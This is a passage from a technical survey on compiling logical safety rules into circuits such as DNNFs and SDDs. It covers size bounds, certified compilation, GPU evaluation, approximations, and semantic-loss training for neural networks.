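Their formulas assign a variable to each edge of a connected graph and specify whether the number of "on" edges at each vertex must be odd or even. Every edge touches two vertices, so the sum of these numbers over all vertices is always even. If the number must be odd at an odd number of vertices, the sum would have to be odd, so no assignment satisfies all the rules and the final circuit is the constant 0. But the compiler first has to combine a large subset of the rules that is still satisfiable, and for suitable graphs that subset has no small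 DNNF. Satisfiable formulas can cause the same problem. Adding a new variable z to every clause makes the whole formula equivalent to z, but the intermediate circuits are still exponentially large.

A top-down compiler does not build these intermediate circuits, though its search can still take exponential time on the same formulas.

### When rules overlap only a little

A formula is certain to have a small circuit if its rules overlap in a simple enough way, as measured by the treewidth of its incidence graph. This graph has a vertex for each variable and each clause, and an edge between each clause and every variable in it. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Its definition uses sets of vertices, called bags, arranged in a tree so that both ends of every edge share a bag and the bags containing any given vertex form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the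 size of the largest bag minus one, for the arrangement that makes this number smallest. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1.

A formula of size n and incidence treewidth k has a DNNF of size 2^O(k) · n. Mengel (2018), in *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas*, credits this bound to his earlier work with Bova, Capelli and Slivovsky. The size is linear in n because a compiler can process the bags of a tree decomposition one at a time, distinguishing only the possible states of the current bag. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that builds a structured d-DNNF in time linear in the input size and exponential only in k. Computing the exact treewidth is NP-hard, but an approximation is enough.

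Rules can have high treewidth even if each involves only a few variables. If a two-variable rule links each pair of neighbouring cells in an m × m grid, the treewidth k equals m. But if every rule relates one time step of a plan to the next, k stays the same as the plan gets longer, so doubling the plan's length roughly doubles the bound on the circuit's size. A rule with many variables can also have low treewidth. For example, "at least one of the 100 exits is open" is a single clause whose incidence graph is a star, which has treewidth 1.

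In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) compiled grid rules of this kind, which forbid two neighbouring cells from both being on. The circuit and a proof of its correctness took up 0.33 GB for a 14 × 14 grid and 3.5 GB for a 16 × 16 grid. The number of variables does not reliably predict size, since a benchmark graph with 561 variables and the same type of rule needed only 0.03 GB.

### What current compilers can handle

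In October 2026, Fichte and Szeider ran d4 on 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 4,000 seconds each. It compiled 123 and timed out on the other 57. Bryant and colleagues had earlier compiled the same number on a 2021 laptop with the same time limit.

The formulas have between 250 and 2.75 million clauses. The circuits that Bryant and colleagues obtained have between 304 and 1.77 billion gates and edges combined, with a median of about 775,000. A processor that does 100 million operations per second would evaluate the median circuit in about 8 milliseconds and the largest in about 18 seconds. Some formulas therefore compile into circuits that are too slow for a controller that acts ten times a second. Ninety of the 180 formulas compiled within 1,000 seconds into circuits that this processor could evaluate in 85 milliseconds or less. Competition organizers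 look for difficult formulas, so the rules for a typical machine are probably easier.

### Proving that the circuit matches the rule

A compiler is complex, and a bug in it could produce a circuit that allows forbidden outputs. Certified compilation removes the need to trust the compiler. In Bryant and colleagues' system, the compiler d4 produces the circuit, a second program writes a proof that the circuit is equivalent to the formula, and a small checker verifies the proof. They proved the checker correct in Lean, a programming language for writing machine-checked proofs.

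The checker first confirms that the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. It then verifies that the circuit outputs 1 for exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. To check each proof step, it assumes the opposite of the step's claim and derives the values this forces until two of them contradict each other.

In the four-variable example, one clause is ¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄. It is false only when x₁ and x₄ are on and x₃ is off. In that case, the gates for "x₃ and x₄ are both off" and "x₃ and x₄ are both on" output 0, so the shared subcircuit for "x₃ equals x₄" also outputs 0. Both inputs to the top OR gate require that subcircuit to output 1, so the circuit outputs 0 whenever the clause is false.

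Safety requires that everything the circuit accepts satisfies the formula. The converse, that the circuit accepts everything that satisfies the formula, ensures that it doesn't block allowed outputs. Blocking them would distort a conditioned policy but not cause a violation. The safety condition is also easier to verify. Fichte and Szeider check it without a written proof, by testing whether the circuit implies each clause. A literal implies a clause if the clause contains it, an AND gate does if at least one of its inputs does, and an OR gate does if all of its inputs do. One pass through the circuit tests 63 clauses, using one bit of a machine word for each. Checking the converse took 77% of the total checking time in their median run.

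Bryant and colleagues fully verified 111 of the 123 compiled formulas and proved only the safety direction for seven of the other 12. Producing and checking a full proof typically took 12.5 times as long as compiling the formula, with a range of 0.27 to 177. Fichte and Szeider fully verified 96 formulas, or 104 with a longer time limit. For those 96, the median times were 3.5 seconds to run d4, 30 seconds to generate the proof and 16 seconds to check it.

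One could question whether the effort is worthwhile, since Bryant and colleagues ran d4 thousands of times without finding a single incorrect result. But they and others did find errors in programs meant to check such results:

- An earlier checking system for d4 accepted proof steps that keep a formula satisfiable but can remove some of its solutions. For example, adding the clause x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ to x₁ ∨ x₃ reduces the number of satisfying assignments from six to four. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that this flaw could make the system accept an incorrect circuit.
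- Bryant and colleagues also wrote a faster checker in C, without proving it correct. Fichte and Szeider found that it reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 circuits because of an arithmetic bug, which they fixed by changing one line. A similar bug in a controller would give a wrong value of Z.
- The Lean checker gave the correct count for all 91, but its correctness proof depended on two unproved lemmas. Fichte and Szeider removed this dependency.

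These proofs start from the CNF formula, so they cannot reveal a mistake made in writing it. Fichte and Szeider's tool helps catch such mistakes by letting the user prove in Lean that the formula matches a more natural definition. For Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, the encoding and its proof took 983 lines. A similar proof for a route planner could show that the formula allows only connected paths that never revisit a cell.

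### Running circuits on GPUs

Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when they can do many similar operations at once. Compiled circuits are a poor fit because their gates have irregular connections, and programs have traditionally evaluated them one gate at a time. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) solves this by arranging the gates in layers. It adds pass-through gates so that each gate takes inputs only from the layer directly below, and it merges duplicate parts. The GPU can then compute a whole layer at once by collecting the inputs of all its gates and adding or multiplying them in groups.

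The table shows the time for one forward and one backward pass, which compute Z and the marginals, on a batch of 128 examples.

| Constraint | SDD nodes | Gate by gate, CPU | Gate by gate, GPU | KLay, CPU | KLay, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid 4×4 Sudoku | 2,408 | 17 ms | 43 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.46 ms |
| Path on a 4×4 grid | 6,610 | 46 ms | 108 ms | 0.53 ms | 0.49 ms |
| Label hierarchy | 9,730 | 127 ms | 176 ms | 1.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
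| Path on a 12×12 Warcraft map | 1,110,234 | 11,485 ms | 18,931 ms | 19 ms | 1.6 ms |

Without layers, the GPU was slower than the CPU on every task. With layers, it evaluated the Warcraft circuit about 7,000 times as fast as the gate-by-gate method on a CPU. This took less time than the 2.8 milliseconds the task's neural network needed for its two passes. The GPU makes little difference for the smaller circuits, which take about a millisecond or less on either processor.

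Rearranging a circuit in this way changes it after compilation, so a proof about the compiler's output does not automatically cover the version that runs. An engineer can compare the two versions with the randomized equivalence test described earlier.

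## Constraints that have no small circuit

Many short, ordinary rules have no circuit small enough to store or evaluate. Compilation happens before deployment, so an engineer can let a compiler run for weeks, but the extra time does not help with these rules.

### Why unlimited compile time is not enough

Darwiche and Marquis state a classical result that they credit to Selman and Kautz (1996) and to Cadoli and Donini (1997). Suppose every formula had a polynomial-size compiled form that implied the same clauses and let a program test in polynomial time whether a given clause follows. Then NP would be contained in P/poly, meaning that any NP problem could be solved by polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length. Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, to its second level. Darwiche and Marquis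 call such a collapse "very unlikely".

The result covers DNNFs because they support the clause test. With 100 variables, there are 1,293,600 possible clauses with three different variables. Each clause C gets its own switch s and becomes ¬s ∨ C. Turning on some switches and turning off the rest leaves exactly the chosen clauses, and the dead-end test then determines whether they can all be satisfied together. One DNNF for the whole collection would therefore solve every satisfiability problem of this kind on 100 variables, each in a single pass. If such DNNFs grew only polynomially with the number of variables, NP would be in P/poly. The argument doesn't depend on how long the DNNF took to build, so using a slower, more thorough compiler would not help.

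### Counting rectangles

A different argument proves, without any unproven assumption, that particular rules have no small circuit. It splits the variables into a left group and a right group, so each assignment has a left half and a right half. A rectangle is the set of assignments formed by combining every left half in one set with every right half in another. A rectangle cover of a rule is a collection of rectangles that together contain exactly the assignments the rule allows.

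A small structured circuit yields a small cover. Any node of the vtree splits the variables into a left group, which lies below the node, and a right group, which contains the rest. For any allowed assignment, tracing down from the output of the (smooth) circuit through one true input of each OR gate and every input of each AND gate leads to a gate g whose variables are exactly the left group. The circuit below g tests only left variables, and the route to g depends only on right variables. Combining any left half that g accepts with any right half that leads to g therefore gives an allowed assignment, and these combinations form a rectangle. Each gate contributes at most one rectangle, so, as Vinall-Smeeth states, the circuit is at least as large as the smallest cover.

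Bova, Capelli, Mengel and Slivovsky (2016) proved a similar bound for unstructured circuits. In this bound, each rectangle may split the variables differently, as long as each side has at least a third of them. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2020) builds on this theorem.

For example, suppose a plant has n valves and n heaters, and valve i and heater i must never be on together. We put all the valves on the left and all the heaters on the right. With two pairs, the allowed states are as follows.

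| | No heater on | Heater 1 on | Heater 2 on | Both heaters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valve on | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Valve 1 on | yes | no | yes | no |
| Valve 2 on | yes | yes | no | no |
| Both valves on | yes | no | no | no |

For n pairs, the diagonal from bottom left to top right contains the 2^n states with exactly one device on in each pair, all of which are allowed. If one rectangle contained two of these states, they would differ in some pair, with the valve on in the first state and the heater on in the second. The rectangle would then also contain the state that combines the first state's valves with the second's heaters, which has both devices in that pair on. That state is forbidden, so each of the 2^n states needs its own rectangle. With 40 pairs, a structured circuit that separates valves from heaters needs more than a trillion gates. *Connecting Width and Structure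 in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) uses the same bound for the mirror-image rule that at least one device in each pair is on.

Determinism adds the requirement that the rectangles be disjoint, because no assignment may satisfy two inputs of the same OR gate. This can greatly increase the number of rectangles needed. For example, the hazard itself, that at least one pair has both devices on, has a cover of only n rectangles, one for each pair, and a DNNF with n AND gates. These rectangles overlap, since several pairs may be on at once, and a disjoint cover needs at least 2^n − 1 rectangles. The proof uses the table written as a matrix of ones and zeros. Each rectangle is a matrix of rank 1, and disjoint rectangles add up to the whole matrix, so their number must be at least the matrix's rank, which here is 2^n − 1. *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation*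 (2017) calls this rank bound a basic fact of communication complexity, the field that studies how much information two parties must exchange to compute something together.

### Rules that are hard under every split

The plant's engineer can avoid the problem by placing each valve next to its heater in the vtree, which gives a circuit of linear size. A rule is hard for every circuit only if no balanced split of its variables separates it well.

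Suppose the devices are the vertices of a graph, and two linked devices must never both be on. If the graph is well connected, every balanced split cuts many links. Many of these links can be chosen so that no other links join their endpoints. Turning off all the other devices leaves separate pairs, each with one device on either side of the split, as in the valve example.

*A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (Berkholz, Mengel and Wilhelm, 2023) uses graphs of this kind to determine which types of rule always compile well. For Boolean variables, the only such types are x = y, x ≠ y, rules that fix a variable's value, and combinations of these. Any other type of rule, including "never both on", can produce families of formulas for which every DNNF is exponentially large in the length of the formula. This is a worst-case result, so a particular set of "never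 both on" rules may still compile easily.

Amarilli and colleagues give a lower bound on circuit size that applies to each formula individually. If a monotone (negation-free) CNF formula keeps both the length of its clauses and the number of clauses containing any variable below a constant, every DNNF for it has size at least 2^Ω(k), where k is its treewidth. Rules of the form "never both on" qualify because renaming "on" as "off" removes the negations without changing the circuit's size. Free binary decision diagrams for these formulas, even with extra OR nodes, need size exponential in the pathwidth, which is defined like treewidth but with the bags arranged in a line. For monotone DNF formulas, the corresponding results cover only structured deterministic circuits and the analogous ordered diagrams.

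Treewidth k largely determines circuit size for these CNF formulas, since a circuit of size 2^O(k) · n always exists. The smallest DNNF for the rule that no two neighbouring cells of an m × m grid are both on therefore grows exponentially with m, which fits the steep growth that Fichte and Szeider measured.

Treewidth is a pessimistic measure for rules with long clauses. Modular treewidth merges all vertices of the incidence graph that have the same neighbours, so variables that appear in exactly the same clauses are counted once. But it does not guarantee as small a circuit as treewidth does. Mengel shows that for every k and every sufficiently large n, some formula of size at most n and modular treewidth at most k has no DNNF smaller than n^Ω(k). Ignoring the constants, for k = 10 and n = 1,000, this bound is n^k, or 10^30, while the same treewidth would guarantee a DNNF of size 2^k · n,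 about a million. The bound also applies to the running time of model counters such as sharpSAT, because a record of their search is a DNNF.

Beame and Liew (2018), in *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting*, derive a lower bound on SDD size from the communication needed to evaluate a rule. Suppose two people each know the values of one group of variables and want to determine whether the rule holds. If they must exchange at least C bits under every split that gives each of them at least a third of the variables, every SDD for the rule has size at least 2^(√C − 1). This holds because, with an SDD of size s, one person can guess the relevant gate and identify it to the other in log₂ s bits. A theorem by Yannakakis converts this protocol into one without guessing that uses at most (log₂ s + 1)² bits.

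One safety rule covers m switches Rᵢ, m switches Tⱼ and m² switches Sᵢⱼ. For every i and j, it allows at most one of Rᵢ, Sᵢⱼ and Tⱼ to be on. A free binary decision diagram for this rule grows only with m², but every SDD for it has size at least 2^(√(m/3) − 1). This bound is weak for systems of realistic size. With m = 300, the system has 90,600 switches, but the bound guarantees only 512 nodes. The smallest SDD may be far larger than this proof guarantees.

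### Sizes for common safety rules

**Permutations and assignments.** Suppose a controller assigns n robots to n docks, one robot to each, with a variable for every robot-dock pair. An OBDD can read the variables robot by robot. It needs to track only which docks are taken and whether the current robot has one, so it has at most n · 2^(n+1) nodes. This is 20,480 for 10 robots, 42 million for 20 and 64 billion for 30. Beame and Liew prove that DNNFs for this rule also grow exponentially, with size at least 2^Ω(√n). They convert any DNNF of size N into a free decision diagram with extra OR nodes, of size at most N · 2^(log² N), then apply an earlier result that such diagrams need size 2^Ω(n) for permutations.

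**Simple paths in a grid.** Each edge of an m × m grid has a variable, and the edges set to true must form a path from start to goal that never revisits a cell. A decision diagram that reads the edges row by row must track which cells in the current row are ends of path fragments, and which ends belong to the same fragment. Fragments cannot cross in a flat grid, so there are at most c^m combinations for some constant c. The diagram's size is therefore 2^O(m), although there are about 2m² variables.

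The rectangle argument gives a lower bound of roughly 2^(m/2) on the size of circuits that separate the upper half of the map from the lower half. A path can cross the middle about m/2 times, each time in either of two neighbouring columns. The column must match in both halves at every crossing, or the path breaks. The argument does not rule out much smaller circuits that use other splits.

**Budgets.** A budget rule says that w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ must not exceed a limit θ, where each weight wᵢ is a non-negative whole number, such as a device's power draw. An OBDD can keep a running total using at most n(θ + 1) nodes, which is small if θ is small. But a rule with large numbers can still have a small OBDD. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) gives the example of 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007, which allow the same assignments, so they have the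 same OBDD for any given variable order.

De Colnet and Mengel cite a 1997 proof by Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima that some budget rules need OBDDs of exponential size under every variable order. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2021) extends the lower bound to DNNFs, and notes that researchers already knew of sets of budget rules that jointly need DNNFs of exponential size.

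**Parity.** A checksum rule requires an even number of certain bits to be on. Each such rule has a small circuit, but a collection of them may not. De Colnet and Mengel consider random collections with 100 times as many bits as rules. With 10,000 bits and 100 rules, there are collections that include at least 99 independent parities when restricted to any third of the bits. All left halves in a rectangle must have the same 100 parities, because they are combined with the same right halves. At most one left half in 2^99 has any given pattern of parities, and the same holds on the right, so a rectangle contains at most one in 2^198 of all assignments. The rules allow at least one assignment in 2^100, so covering the allowed assignments takes at least 2^98 rectangles, or about 3 × 10^29, however the circuit splits its variables.

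Parity also arises on graphs. A set of corridors forms closed patrol loops exactly when an even number of them meet at every junction. For a graph with treewidth k, n edges and at most Δ edges at any vertex, de Colnet and Mengel report that every DNNF representing a satisfiable set of parity rules, one per vertex, has size at least 2^(Ω(k)/Δ)/n. Some graphs with few edges per vertex have treewidth proportional to their number of vertices, so the bound is exponential for these graphs.

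**Connectivity.** A related rule requires the open corridors to connect all the junctions. A decision diagram that processes the map one part at a time must track which junctions on the boundary of the processed part are connected to each other. Ten boundary junctions can be grouped in 115,975 ways, or 16,796 if the map is flat and the groups cannot cross. The number of groupings grows exponentially with the size of the boundary, and the parity bound does not directly show whether a better-designed circuit could avoid this growth.

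### Using a different algorithm

These lower bounds apply to circuits, not to the tasks themselves. Mengel notes that counting the solutions of a system of parity rules is extremely easy with linear algebra. These systems can also be represented compactly as affine decision trees, a compiled form in which each node can test the parity of several variables at once.

Dead ends are often easy to detect without a circuit:

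| Rule | Test whether a partial output can be completed |
|---|---|
| Robots to docks | Find a matching between the remaining robots and docks |
| Budget | Turn every undecided device off and add up the weights |
| Parity | Solve the remaining linear equations |
| Connectivity | Open every undecided corridor and search the graph |

All four tests run in polynomial time, so a gate that only blocks dead ends can use them directly. Conditioning is much harder, because for each of these rules, computing Z exactly for a policy with arbitrary independent probabilities is #P-hard. The linear-algebra shortcut for parity relies on every solution having the same weight, but a trained policy gives solutions different weights.

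### Auxiliary variables and split rules

Auxiliary variables often make a formula shorter. Mengel's hard formulas, for instance, use them to store running parities. But auxiliary variables cannot make a DNNF smaller. Berkholz and colleagues show that replacing both of a variable's literals with the constant 1 removes the variable from a DNNF without enlarging the circuit. Any constraint that has a small DNNF with auxiliary variables therefore also has a small one without them.

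This replacement can destroy determinism in a d-DNNF, so auxiliary variables can help there, but not with conditioning. If every output fixes the values of the auxiliary variables, the replacement preserves determinism, so the auxiliary variables don't help. If some outputs are compatible with several settings of the auxiliary variables, the circuit that includes those variables counts these outputs several times, which makes Z wrong.

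Another option is to divide the rules into groups and compile each group separately. This is enough to check complete outputs, since an output is allowed if every circuit accepts it. However, the circuits can all accept a partial output that cannot be completed. If "V or H must be on" and "H requires F" are in separate groups, each circuit accepts the partial output V = 0, F = 0, even though no value of H satisfies both rules.

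If two groups share only k variables, a program can still get exact answers by trying every setting of those variables. Darwiche and Marquis describe this case split as a way to restore decomposability when conjoining two circuits. Once the shared variables have values, the groups have nothing in common, so

Z = Σ P(s) · Z₁(s) · Z₂(s),

where s ranges over the 2^k settings, P(s) is the policy's probability of s, and Z₁(s) and Z₂(s) are the probabilities that the remaining variables satisfy each group. This takes 1,024 evaluations of each circuit for 10 shared variables and about a billion for 30. The method saves memory at the cost of time, and the time still has a fixed limit.

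### Approximate circuits

A circuit may be much smaller if it only needs to approximate the rule. The safety guarantee still holds if the circuit is an inner approximation, which may reject some allowed outputs but never accepts a forbidden one.

Budgets have a simple inner approximation. Suppose 50 devices share a limit of 10 kW, and their power draws are specified to the milliwatt. An OBDD that keeps an exact running total could need up to 500 million nodes. If the engineer rounds every draw up to a multiple of 10 W, the running total has only 1,001 possible values within the limit, and about 50,000 nodes suffice. Because draws are only rounded up, every output that the smaller diagram accepts is within the true limit. Rounding adds less than 10 W per device, so the diagram still accepts every combination that draws up to 9.5 kW.

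The approximation could rule out most of the outputs preferred by a policy that usually runs the plant at 9.7 kW, even though those outputs are a small share of all combinations. If another rule requires devices that together draw 9.8 kW to be on, the approximation may leave no allowed output, and the controller would need its fallback action.

De Colnet and Mengel define two kinds of approximation. A weak ε-approximation disagrees with the rule on at most a fraction ε of all assignments. This is a poor standard for strict rules because a circuit that rejects everything can meet it. For the driving rules, such a circuit is wrong on only about one label set in 441,000. A strong ε-approximation must keep the number of errors below ε times the number of allowed assignments, which excludes this circuit for any ε below 1.

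Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2011 that every budget rule has a strong approximation by an OBDD of size polynomial in n and 1/ε, even when its exact OBDDs are exponentially large. However, the definition of strong approximation allows errors in both directions, so the approximate OBDD may accept some outputs that exceed the budget. The definition also weights all assignments equally when measuring error, rather than weighting them as the policy does.

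Other rules are also hard to approximate. De Colnet and Mengel prove that some functions need d-DNNFs of size 2^Ω(n) even for a weak approximation with any ε below one half. For the random parity collections, a weak approximation is trivial, but a strong one needs a d-DNNF of size 2^Ω(n) for any ε below 1. Their proof does not extend to DNNFs without determinism, because several overlapping rectangles can share the same wrongly accepted outputs.

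That gap does not matter for inner approximations, because they never accept a forbidden output. In the collection with 10,000 bits and 100 parity rules, each rectangle of allowed assignments contains at most one in 2^98 of all allowed assignments. So an inner approximation with a billion gates, deterministic or not, would be safe but would accept at most one permitted output in 3 × 10^20.

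## Training a network towards a constraint with semantic loss

Engineers can also use a compiled circuit while they train a network, so that the network learns to put more of its probability on allowed outputs. The best-known method is semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2018). It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule holds when each output variable is sampled independently, using the network's probabilities:

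L = −ln Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ).

The sum ranges over the assignments that satisfy the rule. For each one, the first product covers the variables that are on and the second covers those that are off. The sum is therefore Z, and the loss is −ln Z. The loss is 0 when every output the network could produce is allowed, and it grows without limit as Z approaches 0. For the valve controller, the loss is −ln 0.56 = 0.58.

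During training, the engineer multiplies semantic loss by a weight and adds the result to the ordinary loss, which compares the network's outputs with correct labels. Semantic loss needs only the rule, so it also works on unlabeled examples.

### What the gradient does

Training changes each probability according to the derivative of the loss. Z is the average of its values with a given variable on and off, weighted by the variable's probability, so its derivative with respect to that probability is the difference between the two values. With the heater on, the valve rules hold only if the valve is closed and the fan is running, which has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. With the heater off, they always hold. The derivative of Z with respect to the heater's probability is therefore 0.12 − 1 = −0.88, and the derivative of the loss, −ln Z, is 0.88/0.56 ≈ 1.57.

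| Variable | Probability | Z if on | Z if off | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (valve) | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| H (heater) | 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| F (fan) | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.36 |

A positive derivative means that training lowers the probability. The heater's probability falls most, the valve's falls slightly and the fan's rises.

The two passes through a d-DNNF that compute marginals also compute all these derivatives, in time linear in the circuit's size. In the smooth valve circuit, the backward pass assigns 0.7 to F and 0.5 to ¬F, a difference of 0.2, so the derivative in the table is −0.2/0.56 ≈ −0.36. For the rule that exactly one of n classes is correct, Xu and colleagues note that a circuit reduces the time from order n² to order n.

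If each probability comes from a sigmoid, the derivative with respect to the network's score for a variable equals the variable's current probability minus its probability after conditioning. For the heater, this is 0.5 − 0.107 = 0.393. Each training step thus moves the separate probabilities toward those of the conditioned policy.

### Axioms and the wording of rules

Many other functions also reach zero when a network obeys a rule. Xu and colleagues argue for this one by listing properties that a loss should have and proving that only semantic loss, up to a constant factor, has them all. Four of the axioms carry most of the argument:

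- **Monotonicity.** A stricter rule never has a lower loss.
- **Label-literal correspondence.** A rule that only fixes one variable has the same loss as an ordinary label for that variable, −ln p or −ln(1 − p), up to a constant.
- **Additive independence.** If two rules share no variables, the loss of their conjunction is the sum of their losses.
- **Exponential additivity.** If two rules can never both hold, the values of e^(−L) for the two rules add up to the value for "one or the other" (with a suitable choice of constant).

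A rule that fixes every variable is a conjunction of literals, so by the second and third axioms its loss is the negative logarithm of that assignment's probability. Any satisfiable rule is an OR of such assignments, no two of which can hold together. By the fourth axiom, their probabilities add up to Z, so the rule's loss is −ln Z. The theorem depends heavily on this axiom, which already requires e^(−L) to add up like a probability, so someone who doubts that a loss should behave this way has little reason to accept the result.

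Monotonicity also implies that equivalent formulas have the same loss, since each is at least as strict as the other. Losses based on fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, lack this property. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the AND of a and b is max(0, a + b − 1), and their OR is min(1, a + b). The two valve clauses have degrees 0.9 and 0.8, and the whole formula has degree 0.7. Writing the first clause twice lowers this to 0.6. The equivalent formula ¬H ∨ (¬V ∧ F) has degree 0.5, and small changes to the probabilities of V and F no longer affect it, so training would adjust only the heater's probability.

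Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of "exactly one class is correct". One always equaled 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing useful from either.

### The original experiments

The first experiments used the "exactly one class" rule to train image classifiers with few labels. If a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the probability that exactly one is on is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.39. The network can raise this probability only by favoring one class, even when the image is unlabeled. The table compares the test accuracy of these classifiers with that of ladder networks, a leading method at the time.

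| Images | Labels used | Ordinary training | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| FASHION (clothing) | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for semantic loss comes from a single run, and another method had already scored about five points higher. On MNIST, a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3% accuracy, so most of the gain probably came from pushing the network towards confident predictions. Semantic loss made almost no difference when all the labels were available.

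Two further experiments used deliberately simple networks and rules that are much harder to satisfy by chance. In one, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4×4 grid with a third of its edges removed. The dataset had 1,600 examples, split between training, validation and testing. Semantic loss raised the share of test outputs that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were shortest paths from 5.6% to 28.5%.

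In the other experiment, a network saw how a person ranked six types of sushi and predicted their ranking of four more. It had 16 output variables, and only 24 of the 65,536 possible outputs were valid rankings. Semantic loss raised the share of test outputs that were valid from 2.7% to 55.3%, and the share that were fully correct from 1.0% to 13.6%. The accuracy of individual variables fell by about three percentage points in both experiments, because training sacrificed some of it to make the outputs satisfy the constraint.

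### Entropy regularization

Semantic loss treats all allowed outputs alike, so a network can spread its probability over several of them. If it then outputs the more probable value of each variable separately, it may combine parts of different allowed outputs into a forbidden one. Ahmed and colleagues' 2022 paper on entropy regularization therefore added a second penalty, the entropy of the conditioned distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero when one output has all the probability.

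This entropy can be computed in linear time on a smooth d-DNNF. A literal has entropy 0, and an AND gate adds the entropies of its inputs. An OR gate averages the entropies of its inputs, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the entropy of the choice between them. In the valve circuit, the choice between heater off and heater on contributes 0.34. The heater-off side has probability 0.893 and entropy 1.28. The heater-on side allows only one output, so its entropy is 0 and the total is 0.34 + 0.893 × 1.28 = 1.49. The algorithm printed in 2022 had a sign error in the OR-gate step, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues corrected in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024).

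The next table gives the share of test outputs that satisfied the rule. The semantic-loss result for rankings is higher than in the 2018 paper because it comes from a new run.

| Training | 4×4 grid paths | Sushi rankings | 12×12 Warcraft paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 7.0% | 2.7% | 56.9% |
| With semantic loss | 69.9% | 69.8% | 67.4% |
| Also penalizing entropy over all outputs | 75.2% | 80.2% | 67.7% |
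| Also penalizing entropy over allowed outputs | 91.6% | 96.0% | 69.8% |

The improvement is large on the two small tasks, though far greater in validity than in correctness. On the grid task, 91.6% of outputs were valid paths, but only 30.1% were shortest paths, up from 28.5% with semantic loss alone. The improvement on the Warcraft maps is slight, and correctness gained more than validity, with the share of shortest paths rising from 50.9% to 55.0%.

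### Networks that generate one piece at a time

Semantic loss assumes that the outputs are independent given the input. An autoregressive model, such as a language model, instead predicts each output from the earlier ones, which makes even the simplest rule hard to evaluate. For example, the exact probability that the tenth word of a text is "stop" is a sum over every possible choice of the first nine words. In general, computing the probability of a single literal is #P-hard, however small the rule's circuit is.

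Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, avoid this sum by looking only at the neighborhood of one sample:

1. The model generates an output.
2. For each position, the program tries every possible value while keeping the rest of the output fixed, and the model scores each variant. A full Sudoku grid has 81 × 9 = 729 of them.
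3. Rescaling the scores at each position gives the probability of each value there, given everything else in the sample.
4. The program treats these probabilities as independent and feeds them into the circuit. The loss is minus the logarithm of the result.

The circuit's result is exact for this local distribution, but the local distribution only approximates the model. Suppose a valve controller always runs the fan and chooses with equal probability between "fan only", "fan and valve" and "fan and heater". It never breaks a rule, because it never turns on the valve and the heater together. Around the sample "fan only", however, the valve and the heater each have a probability of one half of being on. The local distribution treats them as independent and so gives a probability of one quarter to both being on, which makes the loss penalize a controller that is already safe.

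The method still helped in tests. The share of correctly completed Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries rose from 22.4% to 28.2%, and the share of valid Warcraft paths rose from 76.6% to 79.0%. The team also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to avoid a list of offensive words. With the original model, an automated classifier judged at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 34.1% of prompts. Training the model on its own non-toxic text reduced this to 14.1%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 9.8%. Blocking the listed words during generation reduced it only slightly further, to 9.2%, because text can be toxic without containing them.

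### Why a low loss is not enforcement

After training, the network runs without the circuit, so nothing stops it from producing a forbidden output. In the best result above, 4% of the rankings were still invalid.

The valve controller shows why more training does not solve this. If training adjusts its three scores directly with a step size of 1, the first step reduces the probability of a violation from 44% to 35%. But the gradient shrinks as that probability falls. The controller still breaks a rule in about one decision in 1,000 after 1,000 steps, and in about one in 10,000 after 10,000 steps.

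A network can also have a low average loss and still be dangerous on some inputs. If it breaks the rule half the time on one input in 100, and never on the others, its average semantic loss is only 0.007. And training measures the loss only on the training examples, so a low value is weak evidence that the network will follow the rule on unfamiliar inputs. The output layers described in the next section avoid these problems by keeping the circuit in the network at run time.

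### The dispute over independence

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, determined exactly when a network with independent outputs has no chance of breaking a rule. Some of its variables must have a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and those fixed values must guarantee the rule whatever the other variables do. Logicians call such a set of values an implicant. For the valve, either the heater must be off for certain, or the valve must be closed and the fan on for certain.

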